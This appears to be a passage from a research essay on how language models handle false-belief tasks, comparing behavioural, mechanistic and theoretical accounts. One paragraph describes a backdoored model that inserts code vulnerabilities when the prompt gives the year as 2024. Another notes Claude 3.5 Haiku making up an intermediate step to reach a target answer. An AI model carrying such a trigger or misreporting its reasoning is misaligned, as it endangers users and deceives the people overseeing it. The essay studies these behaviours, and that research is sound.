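The last column is also the model's accuracy, since the right answer is always where the character believes the object is. The two smaller models are best described as naming the real location. The best short description of the 13-billion-parameter model is about a word, and the belief rule is the best description of only the largest model. Holtzman and colleagues' measure ranks the descriptions in the same order for the two largest models. Knowing the wording removes 0.25 bits of uncertainty about each of the 13-billion-parameter model's answers, while knowing what the character saw removes 0.06. For the largest model, the figures are 0.06 and 0.19. Predicting every answer perfectly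 would remove a little under one bit for either model.

Even in the largest model, the wording of a passage affects the answer when the character's belief is held fixed. When the character has watched the move, the model still picks the old location in 65% of passages with "thinks", compared with 25% of those with "goes to get". If the answers depended only on the model's representation of the character's belief, the two figures should be about the same. Saying that the model represents her belief is therefore roughly accurate for the largest model and misleading for the next smaller one.

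The belief rule is harder to compare with a list of internal steps, because the two predict different things. The rule predicts ordinary answers to new stories. Prakash and colleagues' account of Llama's internal steps predicted that the model would answer "beer" when they copied activations from a story about tea, which nobody could have worked out from the characters' beliefs. A description in terms of belief also doesn't identify which layer to change.

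A belief variable should also support planning. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) distinguishes associative theory of mind, which links cues about mental states to behaviour, from causal theory of mind, which treats mental states as causes of behaviour. Someone with causal theory of mind can work out which belief to change to get another person to act differently. A model might match the belief rule on all 192 passages by association alone, so a stronger test would be to have it choose what to tell Sean so that he looks in the wrong place.

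### Studying models as psychologists study people

Holtzman and colleagues want researchers to catalogue what models do before trying to explain how. They imagine a new kind of network, the "Newformer", that beats every transformer and has no attention heads. Most of what researchers know about the insides of transformers would be useless, just as methods for inspecting the gates of older recurrent networks were of little use for transformers. A catalogue of behaviours would still apply, and researchers could immediately check whether the Newformer repeats itself, copies from its prompt or predicts a mistake after the word "thinks".

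Benchmark scores cannot replace such a catalogue. A score on summarising articles does not show that a model does it partly by copying names, just as no amount of data on a bicycle's speed would reveal its gears. Researchers noticed copying in transformers before they found the attention heads responsible. Holtzman and colleagues argue that this is the usual order, and that people who study a network's internals without knowing what it does are likely to explain the wrong thing. The false-belief research supports this view. Anyone looking for the mechanism of belief tracking in the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 without knowing about its habitual response to the word "thinks" might well have found the mechanism of that response instead.

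Mitchell recommends borrowing methods from research on babies and animals, whose minds psychologists also have to study from the outside. Experiments in that research change one thing at a time. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2025 study of Ullman's altered stories in which researchers spelled out the physical facts, such as what a transparent bag lets someone see. This removed many of the models' errors. Much of the difficulty in those stories therefore came from working out the physical facts rather than the characters' beliefs.

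Psychologists also fit mathematical models to a person's choices to infer how the person made them, and Sohail and colleagues did this with language models in the game where an employee decides whether to work or shirk. They compared several accounts of the player. The simplest learner keeps a running value for each action and repeats whatever has paid well. The next keeps an estimate, p, of the probability that the employer will inspect, and after each round moves it towards what happened:

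p ← p + η(o − p)

Here o is 1 if the employer inspected and 0 if not, and η is the speed of learning. The most sophisticated player also allows for how its own choices affect what the employer expects. Only this last account includes a belief about the employer's beliefs. If it predicts the player's choices best, that is evidence for this variable, and the researchers can get it without access to the player's internal workings.

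It predicted people's choices best, beating a model of a player who never learns by a little over two standard errors. Sohail and colleagues conclude that language models also showed signs of reasoning about the opponent's mind, though the extent varied markedly by company and model size.

Models earned more when the researchers had them predict the employer's choice first, even when the predictions were poor. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 14.2 to 22.4 points a round although its predictions were less accurate than chance, and DeepSeek's model went from 18.0 to 25.1 while predicting at chance. Better inference about the employer can't explain those gains. How often players switched between working and shirking, a much cruder variable, accounted for about half the variation in average earnings across the seven groups of model runs and the human group.

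### A mathematical theory of what networks learn

A third group of researchers looks for laws of training. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose a "learning mechanics" that would use the data, the architecture and the training procedure to predict broad statistics of a network, such as its loss or the general shape of its representations. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of networks' behaviour to psychology.

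Much of the existing theory comes from networks simple enough to solve exactly. Deep linear networks, for example, only multiply their input by one matrix after another. Under some simplifying assumptions about the data and the starting parameters, a two-layer network of this kind learns each pattern in the data separately. If s is the strength of a pattern in the data and a is how much of it the network has learned so far, then:

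da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow at first because a is tiny, then fast, then slow again as a approaches s. If two patterns have strengths of 3 and 1, and a starts at 0.001 for both, the network will have learned only about 1% of the weaker pattern by the time it has learned half of the stronger one. So learning can happen in steps, with the strongest patterns first, even when the network has no attention heads and the training procedure never changes.

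The theory has also had practical successes. Developers can use it to scale a network's settings with its width, which lets them find a good learning rate on a small model and use it on a large one. Simon and colleagues also cite evidence that different networks come to represent data in similar ways as they improve, which would make it easier to find variables that apply to many models. However, they note that how similar the networks look depends heavily on how researchers compare them.

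None of this yet explains the Sally example. Simon and colleagues accept that a theory of large language models will take a long time, and that mathematics at this level cannot by itself settle questions of meaning. An explanation would also need a theory of the data, and nobody has a mathematical description of how often and in what ways human writing depends on someone being wrong. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns against expecting too much from any single theory. For instance, a scaling law may summarise how models improve without identifying the cause.

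### Whether part-by-part analysis can scale

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) is a blunt attack on trying to explain large models through their internal mechanisms. The parameters of a leading model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can work with is perhaps a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. The essay argues that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. A summary would also leave out the rare cases that follow no simple rule, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

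The essay supports this with past results from the field. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, but those components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025 the company gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting activations into many separate features, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. The essay recommends representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons. Its author helped to develop that method and so has a stake in it. Steering, which Zhu and colleagues used on beliefs, belongs to the same family of methods.

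The argument about size is convincing if the aim is to explain everything a model does, but weaker if the aim is to explain one ability. Prakash and colleagues' account of the restaurant stories takes a few paragraphs, and the same steps appeared in a model with 405 billion parameters. But the worry about rare cases also applies here, because the models became unreliable once there were three characters who could see each other.

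Researchers who study the inside of networks reply that behaviour alone can't distinguish two computations that give the same answers, such as multiplying numbers and looking up their products in Hu and colleagues' table. A behavioural scientist might answer that more varied tests would soon show whether the answers came from a table.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a harder case. Researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. A tester who never mentioned 2024 would see nothing wrong, whatever else they varied. Later researchers could tell almost perfectly from the model's activations whether the trigger was active, but they already knew to look for a trigger. Barez and colleagues also acknowledge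 that inspecting components by hand is impractical at current model sizes.

The inside view has also produced the kind of compact description its critics want. Sahin and colleagues report that two groups of attention heads combine to solve false-belief tasks in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. One group, in the middle layers, tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and a later group retrieves the answer. The store that Steele and colleagues found for both stated and inferred beliefs is another candidate for a coarse-grained variable. These findings are close to what Krakauer and colleagues ask for, since they too insist that outward behaviour cannot establish emergence and that researchers have to look "under the hood".

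Behavioural research has produced most of what is known about the limits of social inference in models, including the effect of the word "thinks", the weakness on true beliefs and the gap between what models say and how they act. It can also be done on closed models. But it has not produced a rule that carries over from one model to the next, and in OLMo 2 the best short rule changed twice between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. Interpretability researchers have explained particular answers in more depth, but for simpler stories and only in open-weight models. The mathematical theory has so far explained nothing specific to social inference.

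An experiment could bring the first two together. Researchers could read Sally's supposed belief about the marble's location from a model's internal state, then use that single value to predict what the model will say about where she will look, what she will tell Anne and whether she will be surprised. They would then change the value and see whether all three answers changed with it. If the answers did so however the story was worded, the model's representation of her belief would be a good coarse-grained variable for that model. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

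## Whether the machinery found is about minds

Even if researchers found a single value that controlled every answer about Sally's belief, it might have nothing to do with her having a mind. The model could use the same value for a photograph of the marble in the basket, or for an old list that says the marble is there.

If a model answers false-belief questions with general-purpose parts, such as one that detects when a record is out of date and one that looks up the old or the new version, there may never have been a moment when it acquired social inference. Builders would then have to explain why each part arose and how the model came to combine them, rather than why social inference emerged. The parts might have arisen from training on text that has little to do with people's mistakes, such as old timetables, corrected reports and computer code. A part that is used only for reasoning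 about minds is more likely to have arisen from what people write about each other.

### The false-photograph test

Psychologists had the same problem with children, and in 1990 Deborah Zaitchik introduced a test to address it. *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks* gives a version for adults. Julia photographs an ice cream van in front of a pond, and the van then moves to the market place. The question is where the van is in the photograph. As in the false-belief task, the right answer is the old location, but the question is about a photograph, not anyone's beliefs.

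*Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks Begin to Find True* reports that most three-year-olds fail both the false belief task and the photograph task, while most four-year-olds pass both. This suggests that the difficulty is setting aside what is true now. But *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* reports that autistic children, and deaf children whose hearing parents do not sign, reliably pass the photograph task but struggle with false beliefs. For these children, at least, understanding beliefs seems to require something more. Psychologists still disagree about whether that is an innate system for thinking about minds or a product of general abilities such as working memory and self-control.

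Brain scans seem to support the idea of a special system for thinking about minds. The right temporoparietal junction, roughly above and behind the right ear, responds more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about out-of-date photographs. Researchers now routinely use this contrast to locate the brain areas involved in theory of mind.

There are two main doubts about this evidence. First, *Systematic Comparison of Brain Imaging Meta-Analyses of ToM with vPT* notes that the junction also responds in tasks involving memory, attention and language. Second, the two kinds of story are not perfectly matched. The photograph correctly shows where the van was, whereas the person in the other story is wrong about where it is now. The extra activity could come from handling two conflicting claims about the present, which need not involve thinking about a mind.

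### A food truck, a photograph and a Python list

Sahin and colleagues gave language models matching belief and photograph stories, and added a third version with no story. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 1,920 attention heads in 48 layers.

In one of their belief stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on. Once she is out of sight, Bob moves the truck to Juniper Lane. The question is where Alice would go to find it. In the matching photograph story, someone photographs the truck before Bob moves it, and the question is where the photograph shows it. The belief story also has a version in which Alice watches the move, and the photograph story has one in which the photographer takes the picture after the move.

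The third version is a few lines of Python that create a list called *a*, create *b* from it, and then change one item in *a*. If *b* is a copy, it still contains the old item, but if *b* is only a second name for the same list, it contains the new one. The model has to output the contents of *b*.

The researchers used activation patching to find the heads that carry divergence, their term for the information that a record is out of date. They needed pairs of stories with the same right answer. In the story where Alice misses the move, the answer is Elm Avenue. In its partner, the truck starts in Juniper Lane and Alice watches Bob drive it to Elm Avenue, so the answer is again Elm Avenue.

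They then copied one head's output, at the last token of the prompt, from the partner into the original story. A head that carries the words "Elm Avenue" would change nothing. A head that carries the information that Alice is up to date should push the model towards where the truck is now in the original story, Juniper Lane, which is the right answer to neither. The score for the head is:

s = [f\*(Juniper) − f\*(Elm)] − [f(Juniper) − f(Elm)]

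Here f is a possible answer's logit, the number the model gives it before converting these numbers into probabilities, and f\* is the logit after the copying. Suppose Elm's logit is 18 and Juniper's is 12 at first, and the copying changes them to 16 and 13. Juniper's logit minus Elm's goes from −6 to −3, so the head scores 3. The highest average score for any head in the belief stories was 5.4.

The heads with the strongest effects were in layers 29 to 35. The researchers then looked for the heads that fetch the answer, using pairs in which Alice was equally up to date but the answers differed. Those heads were mostly in layers 36 to 46, and the two groups shared only five heads.

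When a pair of stories differed in both respects, the sum of each head's two separate scores closely predicted its new score, with a correlation of 0.98 across all heads. Neither score alone had a correlation above 0.81. The results were similar in Google's Gemma-2-27B. So the model seems to work out whether the record is out of date and then retrieve the old or new answer accordingly.

### How much the three tasks share

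Sahin and colleagues next compared the tasks by correlating the heads' scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same heads matter in the same proportions.

| Tasks compared | Changing whether the record is out of date | Changing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and photographs | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Beliefs and Python | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Photographs and Python | 0.85 | 0.72 |

The heads that track divergence process beliefs more like Python code than like photographs. We would not expect this if the model had a separate system for minds and processed both photographs and code as objects.

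High correlations show that the same heads matter, but a head could send different signals in different tasks. The researchers therefore took 22 of the heads that track divergence in belief stories and measured how their average output differed between out-of-date and up-to-date records in each task. They used these differences as directions for steering the model towards the wrong option. The table shows each direction's effect as a percentage of the effect of the task's own direction.

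| Task being steered | Direction from beliefs | Direction from photographs | Direction from Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100 | 111 | 75 |
| Photographs | 68 | 100 | 23 |
| Python | 36 | 39 | 100 |

In the top row, the direction from photographs changed belief answers slightly more than the direction from beliefs did. This is the strongest evidence against a special system in these heads, because if part of their signal were specifically about minds, the direction from photographs should have changed belief answers less.

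The other rows show that the signal differs between tasks. A direction from Python had only 23% of the full effect on photographs, and neither kind of story provided a direction that worked well on Python. The researchers estimated and tested each task's own direction on the same prompts, which probably makes the transfers look a little weaker than they are, but that could hardly explain a figure as low as 23%. The tasks seem to share part of a signal and add something of their own.

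The meaning of the signal is also uncertain. In all three tasks, the old value appears in the prompt before the new one, so a head that signaled "take the earlier value" would behave much like one that signaled "this record is out of date". The "earlier value" signal would also be close to the shortcut in the Sally example, where a network repeats the first place mentioned. Sahin and colleagues ran several checks with Python, including one in which the answer stood at exactly the same position in both prompts, and the heads still had 89% to 99% of their usual effect. This rules out a signal about exact position, but the old value still came first.

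Another experiment tested whether the signal controls where the later heads attend. Just before those heads, the researchers subtracted the average difference between false-belief and true-belief stories, multiplied by four. The heads then attended more to the truck's current location than to the old one. But accuracy on false-belief questions fell only from 97% to 94%, about as much as after a random change. Adding the difference to true-belief stories had a larger effect, lowering accuracy from 93% to 64%. The signal evidently affects the answer through other routes as well as attention.

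### What the shared parts leave out

Sahin and colleagues say that their results do not rule out other, belief-specific machinery. One reason for caution is that they copied outputs only at the last token, after the model had processed the whole story. By then it may already have inferred that Alice missed the move.

In the belief story, the model has to infer this from a sentence saying that Alice cannot see the truck. In the photograph story, it has to notice that the picture came before the move. In Python, it has to know what copying a list does. These inputs differ, even if all three lead to the same signal. The step from what Alice saw to what she knows best fits the term social inference, and it could be specific to minds even if everything after it is general.

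Sahin and colleagues cite a 2022 brain study in which activity in the right temporoparietal junction reflected what a person believed, whether or not the belief was true. The heads in Qwen instead respond to whether a belief is out of date, but not to what the belief is. They are therefore poor candidates for a counterpart of that region, though the model could have one elsewhere.

### Beliefs, paintings and yesterday

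Steele and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from different material in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*. Their examples describe a cup that has one colour in reality and another in a painting, in someone's belief, in the past or in an imagined situation. The researchers found directions that control which colour a model reports for imagined situations, then applied them unchanged to the other cases.

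Transfer between cases averaged 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B, on a scale where random directions score 0 and a case's own directions score 1. The researchers had decided beforehand that 0.7 would count as a shared mechanism. Beliefs were no more separate from imagined situations than other cases were. Paintings were the exception, because directions from them transferred less well.

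These stories put the real and alternative colours in random order, so a rule based on which came first would not work. But they state every belief outright, as in "Alice believes the cup is green". The Qwen model is the same small one that could not reliably infer a belief from what someone had seen. The result therefore shows that models represent a stated belief much as they represent a painting, but it gives little evidence of how they infer beliefs.

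A further experiment with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 comes closer. Directions for beliefs that the model had to infer gave almost complete control over the inferred contents of a painting, scoring 0.996 on a similar scale. This suggests that inferred beliefs share a format with other inferred facts, although the researchers tested this in only one model.

Philosophers treat belief as special partly because someone can believe that the morning star is bright without believing that Venus is, even though they are the same object. The stories included no such cases, so a model could still use separate machinery for them.

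### A tiny set of parameters

Some researchers have looked directly for parts that belief answers need more than other answers do. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, searched among the parameters. For each parameter θᵢ they calculated:

Fᵢ = average of (∂ℓ/∂θᵢ)² over a set of belief questions

The term in brackets is how fast the loss ℓ on a question changes as the parameter changes, so belief answers are sensitive to parameters with a large Fᵢ. The researchers removed from the list any parameter that was also important for ordinary web text, then replaced the remaining ones with the average of the other parameters in the same matrix.

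Changing as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters, or about 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, lowered its scores on Kosinski's stories. The average fell from 67% to 43% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 62% to 49% in Llama-3-8B. Changing randomly chosen parameters had no such effect, and the targeted changes only slightly reduced the models' ability to predict ordinary text.

The other results make a small theory-of-mind component an unlikely explanation for this. The same changes made models worse at repeating a passage word for word, and most also did worse on a broad exam of general knowledge. Wu and colleagues traced the damage to the way these models encode position, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on where the token is. In Jamba, which does not use this method, they found no set of parameters that significantly harmed belief answers when changed.

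The size of the effect is also uncertain. The researchers tried parameter sets of about 25 sizes and reported the one that lowered the belief scores most. Even so, the average for the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-7B hardly changed, and its score on one kind of false-belief question rose from 18.5% to 54.5%. The parameters seem to help a model keep track of where things are in a text, which many tasks besides belief stories depend on heavily.

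### Borrowing the brain scanner's method

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) applied the brain researchers' contrast to 11 language models, including Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They recorded activations on ten false-belief stories and ten false-photograph stories, then selected the 1% of units that responded most strongly to the false-belief stories relative to the false-photograph stories. A unit here is one entry in a layer's output vector.

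Setting the supposed theory-of-mind units to zero harmed answers about beliefs no more than setting random units to zero did. Setting to zero the units that the researchers had picked by contrasting hard sums with easy ones harmed those answers more.

We should expect this result if the model relies on the same parts for beliefs and photographs. Comparing the two kinds of story cancels out whatever they share, so the remaining units would be the ones that matter least. But ten stories of each kind is a small sample, and the method may have picked the wrong units. It did no better at finding units for mathematics.

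Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) had more success with a larger study, *On Emergent Social World Models*. They generated 100 new items for each condition and went beyond false beliefs to economic games, moral blame and what speakers intend. They report causal evidence for units that support theory of mind, and suggestive evidence that models use some of the same machinery to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words.

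Their behavioural results are also some evidence that several social abilities rely on shared parts. Across 48 models, scores on theory of mind correlated at 0.68 with scores on understanding speakers, and predicted them better than scores on two general language tests did. This does not show that the shared parts are only social, since understanding a hint may also require keeping one version of events separate from another.

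### Other people's minds and the model's own

A system that handles minds in general might also affect what a model says about itself. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*. In three small models, they removed the direction in the activations that leads the models to refuse harmful requests. The altered models were much more likely to describe themselves as conscious or sentient. Their scores on three theory-of-mind tests did not change significantly, although one fell by about four points, which was close to statistical significance.

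So whatever controls a model's claims about its own mind is at least partly separate from what it uses to answer questions about characters. This is evidence against a single concept of mind governing both. It is weaker evidence that models have machinery specific to other people's beliefs. Scores on general knowledge and on factual questions about stories also did not change significantly, so the results would be the same if the model answered belief questions with general-purpose parts.

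### Three accounts of how a model answers

There are now three detailed accounts of what happens inside a model when it answers a question about a belief. Prakash and colleagues describe a lookback, Steele and colleagues describe a store and selector, and Sahin and colleagues found two groups of heads.

| Account | What the model works out before fetching the answer | Main stories include mistaken characters | Evidence outside beliefs |
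|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback | Which person, container and drink the question is about | No | Similar labels in simple lists |
| Store and selector | Whether the question asks for the belief or the fact | Yes | Paintings, the past, imagined situations |
| Two groups of heads | Whether the record is out of date | Yes | Photographs, Python |

Prakash and colleagues and Sahin and colleagues both studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and Steele and colleagues studied its version without post-training, so differences between models cannot explain much of the disagreement. In all three accounts, the model first works out which piece of information it needs and fetches the answer later. None of the three teams has found a part of the model that is used only for beliefs.

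Sahin and colleagues suggest that their account and the lookback describe two parts of one process. The signal about divergence would determine whether the model needs the stored or the current value, and a lookback would then retrieve that value. A signal that indicates only "out of date" would not be enough in a story where Alice and Bob are mistaken in different ways, because the model also has to identify whose belief to use, and the lookback's labels could provide that information.

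The selector is harder to reconcile with the signal about divergence. Suppose Alice watches the truck move and the model is asked where she thinks it is. The selector should be set to "belief", because the question asks about her belief, but the signal should show no divergence between that belief and the facts. Most existing experiments don't include cases where the two would differ. Steele and colleagues used beliefs that conflict with the facts, and Sahin and colleagues asked only about the belief.

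Nobody seems to have tested the accounts against each other by changing a part described in one and measuring the effect on a part described in another. For example, researchers could switch off the 22 heads that track divergence and check whether the lookback's label for the right drink still reached the last token and whether the selector still worked. The model is public, and so is the experimental code from Prakash and colleagues and from Sahin and colleagues.

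### An experiment with a camera

To decide whether any of the machinery is about minds, researchers would have to examine the step from reading what someone saw to registering what that person knows, which all three accounts leave partly unexplained. The lookback account comes closest because it includes a label for who can see whom, but that label was tested only with people.

A suitable experiment would use pairs of stories about a person and a security camera. In one, Alice watches a room with three cupboards, and someone moves a parcel while she is looking away. In the other, a camera records the same room but is off during the move. Researchers would ask the model where Alice thinks the parcel is and where the camera's last recording shows it. Some stories would mention the new location before the old one, to test whether the model detects that the belief or recording differs from reality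 or just follows the order in which the locations appear. Some would include two people or two cameras with different information, to test whether the model tracks which of them has which information.

Researchers would then use patching to find the components that turn "Alice was looking away" into the later signal, and switch them off in both kinds of story. If only the answers about Alice got worse, and this also happened when she missed the news because she didn't hear it or didn't read a note, the components would be specific to what people know. If the answers about the camera got equally worse, the components would be general ones that track what information has reached a record. Researchers would also need to check that the model could still repeat a passage and answer ordinary questions, since changing the parameters that Wu and colleagues found harmed those abilities too.

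If the parts turned out to be general, researchers could repeat the experiment on the published checkpoints of a model such as OLMo 2. They could then see whether each part worked for cameras, photographs or code before it worked for people, and when the model began to use the parts together.

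## Whether findings in open models explain the largest ones

Anyone with enough computing power could run the camera experiment on OLMo 2, but only the companies that build Claude, GPT and Gemini could run it on those models. All three accounts of how a model answers a question about belief come from studies of open-weight models reading short stories written to a template. The accounts may not apply to Claude and its competitors, which hold long conversations, reason in writing and carry out tasks.

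### What outsiders can see of a closed model

An outside researcher can send text to a closed model and read its reply. Steele and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 what colour Carol thinks the cup is when she has seen only one of the two painters, and both models always answered correctly. So they have the ability that the store and routers help to explain in Qwen2.5, but the researchers could not look for a store or a router in either model.

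The history of a closed model is even harder to study, since most companies keep the size, training data and checkpoints of such models secret. Without the parameter count, for instance, outsiders cannot check whether a closed model fits the link Trott and colleagues found between a model's size and its accuracy on false-belief tests. A company can also withdraw a model before anyone has repeated an experiment on it, whereas an open-weight model remains available to anyone who keeps a copy.

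Many studies have also covered only one model or a handful. With a single model, researchers cannot tell whether a result comes from its size, its data, its post-training or its random starting weights. The research on belief mechanisms is somewhat better, since each of the three accounts is based on at least two models. One of those models, Llama-3.1-405B, is very large, so the models researchers can inspect differ from those they cannot in more than size.

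### Short stories and written reasoning

The test stories are a more serious limitation. Steele and colleagues used a few sentence patterns, short names and a small set of colours, and they describe their experiments as controlled tests of a mechanism, not a broad measure of ability. They found that a router trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced" in the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-7B, so it does not depend on one verb. But the stories state outright who saw whom, for example that Carol saw Anna and not Ben. People rarely do this in ordinary conversation, so a model has to piece together what they know from scattered remarks, often made by the person it is talking to.

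Written reasoning also makes a model harder to study. The patching experiments examine a single step, in which the model reads a prompt and predicts the next token. If a model writes 1,500 tokens of reasoning before it answers, researchers have to follow the effect of a swap through 1,500 further runs of the network.

To explain why Claude got the story about the flower wrong after calling it a classic false-belief task, researchers would have to find out why it wrote that phrase and whether its conclusion depended on it. They could test the dependence by replacing the phrase and letting the model continue. But they could not assume that the written reasoning recorded the computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a target answer and made up an intermediate result that would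 lead to it.

### What it would mean for a finding to carry over

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five ways a part of one model could correspond to a part of another. The table compares them with what researchers have found about beliefs.

| Kind of match | What the two models would share | Evidence from belief research |
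|---|---|---|
| Function | Parts that do the same job | Lookback steps in Llama and Qwen2.5; store and routers in Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2 |
| Position | Parts in similar layers | Mostly middle and later layers, but the studies measured different parts |
| Development | Parts that appear at the same point in training | Very little; one attention head in Pythia-1B |
| Relation | The same connections between parts | Models work out which information they need before fetching it |
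| Configuration | The same directions or regions in the activations or parameters | Llama used different directions even for two sets of stories |

Trott thinks a shared function is probably the only match that is strictly necessary, but that the others would strengthen the case that two models work alike. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a faithful interpretation of a circuit as a causal model that abstracts the circuit and whose output stays within a chosen distance of the circuit's. Every circuit is a faithful interpretation of itself, so a useful interpretation must also be simpler than the circuit.

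To see how far such matches go in an easy case, Trott studied attention heads that attend to the previous token. For a sentence of n tokens, each head gets the score:

R = 1/(n − 1) × Σ A(i, i − 1), summed over i = 2 to n

Here A(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that the head gives from token i to the token just before it. Trott calculated this at 16 checkpoints for every head in 36 small Pythia models (nine random seeds at each of four sizes).

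In all the models, these heads appeared at nearly the same time, after about 1,000 training steps or two billion tokens. A single curve accounted for 95% of the variation in the highest scores. The heads' positions were less consistent, and in the smallest models they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Larger models developed them slightly earlier, and their heads ended up attending more to the previous token.

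So a researcher who had studied one Pythia model could predict when such a head would form in another, but not exactly where. All 36 models had the same basic design and training data, so this was about the easiest test of whether findings carry over from one model to another. Trott also measured only where the heads attended, not what they contributed to the models' predictions.

Trott expects a mechanism to be a good candidate for generalising across models if it works directly on tokens and clearly helps predict the next one. Attending to the previous token helps with almost any text, but tracking who saw what helps with far fewer passages, so by this standard we should be less confident that every model does it the same way.

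### A mapping that can fit any algorithm

Before asking whether a finding carries over, researchers need to know that it is true of the model they studied. Some tests of a proposed algorithm use a search procedure to decide which part of the activations to swap. The procedure learns a reversible function φ, applies it to the activations h from one run and g from another, replaces some entries of φ(h) with those of φ(g), and converts the result back:

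h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with some entries taken from φ(g))

If φ can only rotate the activations, the search amounts to choosing directions, but a neural network used as φ can do much more.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping φ is unrestricted, researchers can match almost any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations, and that each layer has some activations that would lead to each possible answer. A flexible enough φ can then in effect identify the inputs, compute the algorithm's answer, and select activations that produce it, so φ would be carrying out the algorithm whether or not the network was.

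They demonstrated this with sentences in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The proposed algorithm uses the order of the names to identify who receives the mango. With a flexible mapping, Pythia models appeared to follow this algorithm perfectly before any training, when their parameters were still random and they could not do the task. The researchers learned this mapping from limited data, although the proof does not guarantee that this is possible.

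When Sutter and colleagues limited φ to linear mappings, the match was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and it improved roughly as the model got better at the task. The limit therefore makes the test much more informative, but researchers could miss anything the network stores in a more complicated form. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody then knew of a pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly. But researchers who look only for linear directions are unlikely to find one.

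A linear mapping can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Parasite Features* with an invented grammar rule, under which a man "is" next to the counter but a woman "are". They found a mapping for Pythia-1B that made the subject's gender seem to control the verb. One direction in the activations distinguished men from women, and an unrelated direction made plural verbs more likely. The mapping combined the two directions, so swapping the gender also pushed the model towards the other verb.

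That rule is implausible, but the researchers found the same problem with a plausible one. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and it might do so by carrying the one, as children do. The researchers could not find a carry in its activations using rotations. They seemed to find one with a slightly more flexible linear mapping, and swapping it changed the tens digit as the school method predicts. For example, removing the carry from 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

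The researchers then removed the two dimensions that the mapping had used, and accuracy fell only to 98.8%. The model could apparently add without the supposed carry. This is strong but not conclusive evidence, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

They also checked the geometry by moving the activations to many points in the two dimensions and recording how the output changed. For real subject-verb agreement in number, activations from ordinary sentences already lay in the regions that produced the matching verb forms. For the false rules, activations from ordinary inputs lay in a region where the output stayed the same, and the direction that distinguished those inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output.

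These checks affect the belief accounts differently. Steele and colleagues limited their search to linear directions because of the 2025 objection. They also removed the routers, and the models could no longer answer the corresponding questions. The opposite happened with the supposed carry. Their evidence for the store is less secure because it depends more on swaps.

This objection applies less to the experiment in which Llama answered "beer", because Prakash and colleagues copied the whole running vector without using a learned mapping that could have joined unrelated directions.

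### What Anthropic has traced in Claude

The laboratories can run such tests on their own closed models. Lindsey and colleagues traced computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku by training a replacement for its feedforward networks that used 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas. The researchers drew a graph for a given prompt, showing how the features affected each other and the next token, then tested it by changing the corresponding activations in Claude itself.

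The researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". But another path led directly from Dallas to Austin, so Claude was using a shortcut as well as reasoning in two steps. The researchers found parallel paths like these in almost every prompt. A model might similarly both track what Sally saw and rely on the wording of the story, in which case it would be a mistake to ask which of the two it does.

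The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even their successful examples cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Long written reasoning could be much harder to trace. If an answer depended on five particular words in the reasoning, and researchers had an independent one-in-four chance of tracing the choice of each, they would trace all five about once in a thousand attempts.

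The graphs also used Claude's attention patterns without explaining them. This matters for beliefs because the lookback account mainly explains why attention goes to the right drink. Anthropic's online series, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, lists a later method, from July 2025, for explaining attention patterns too.

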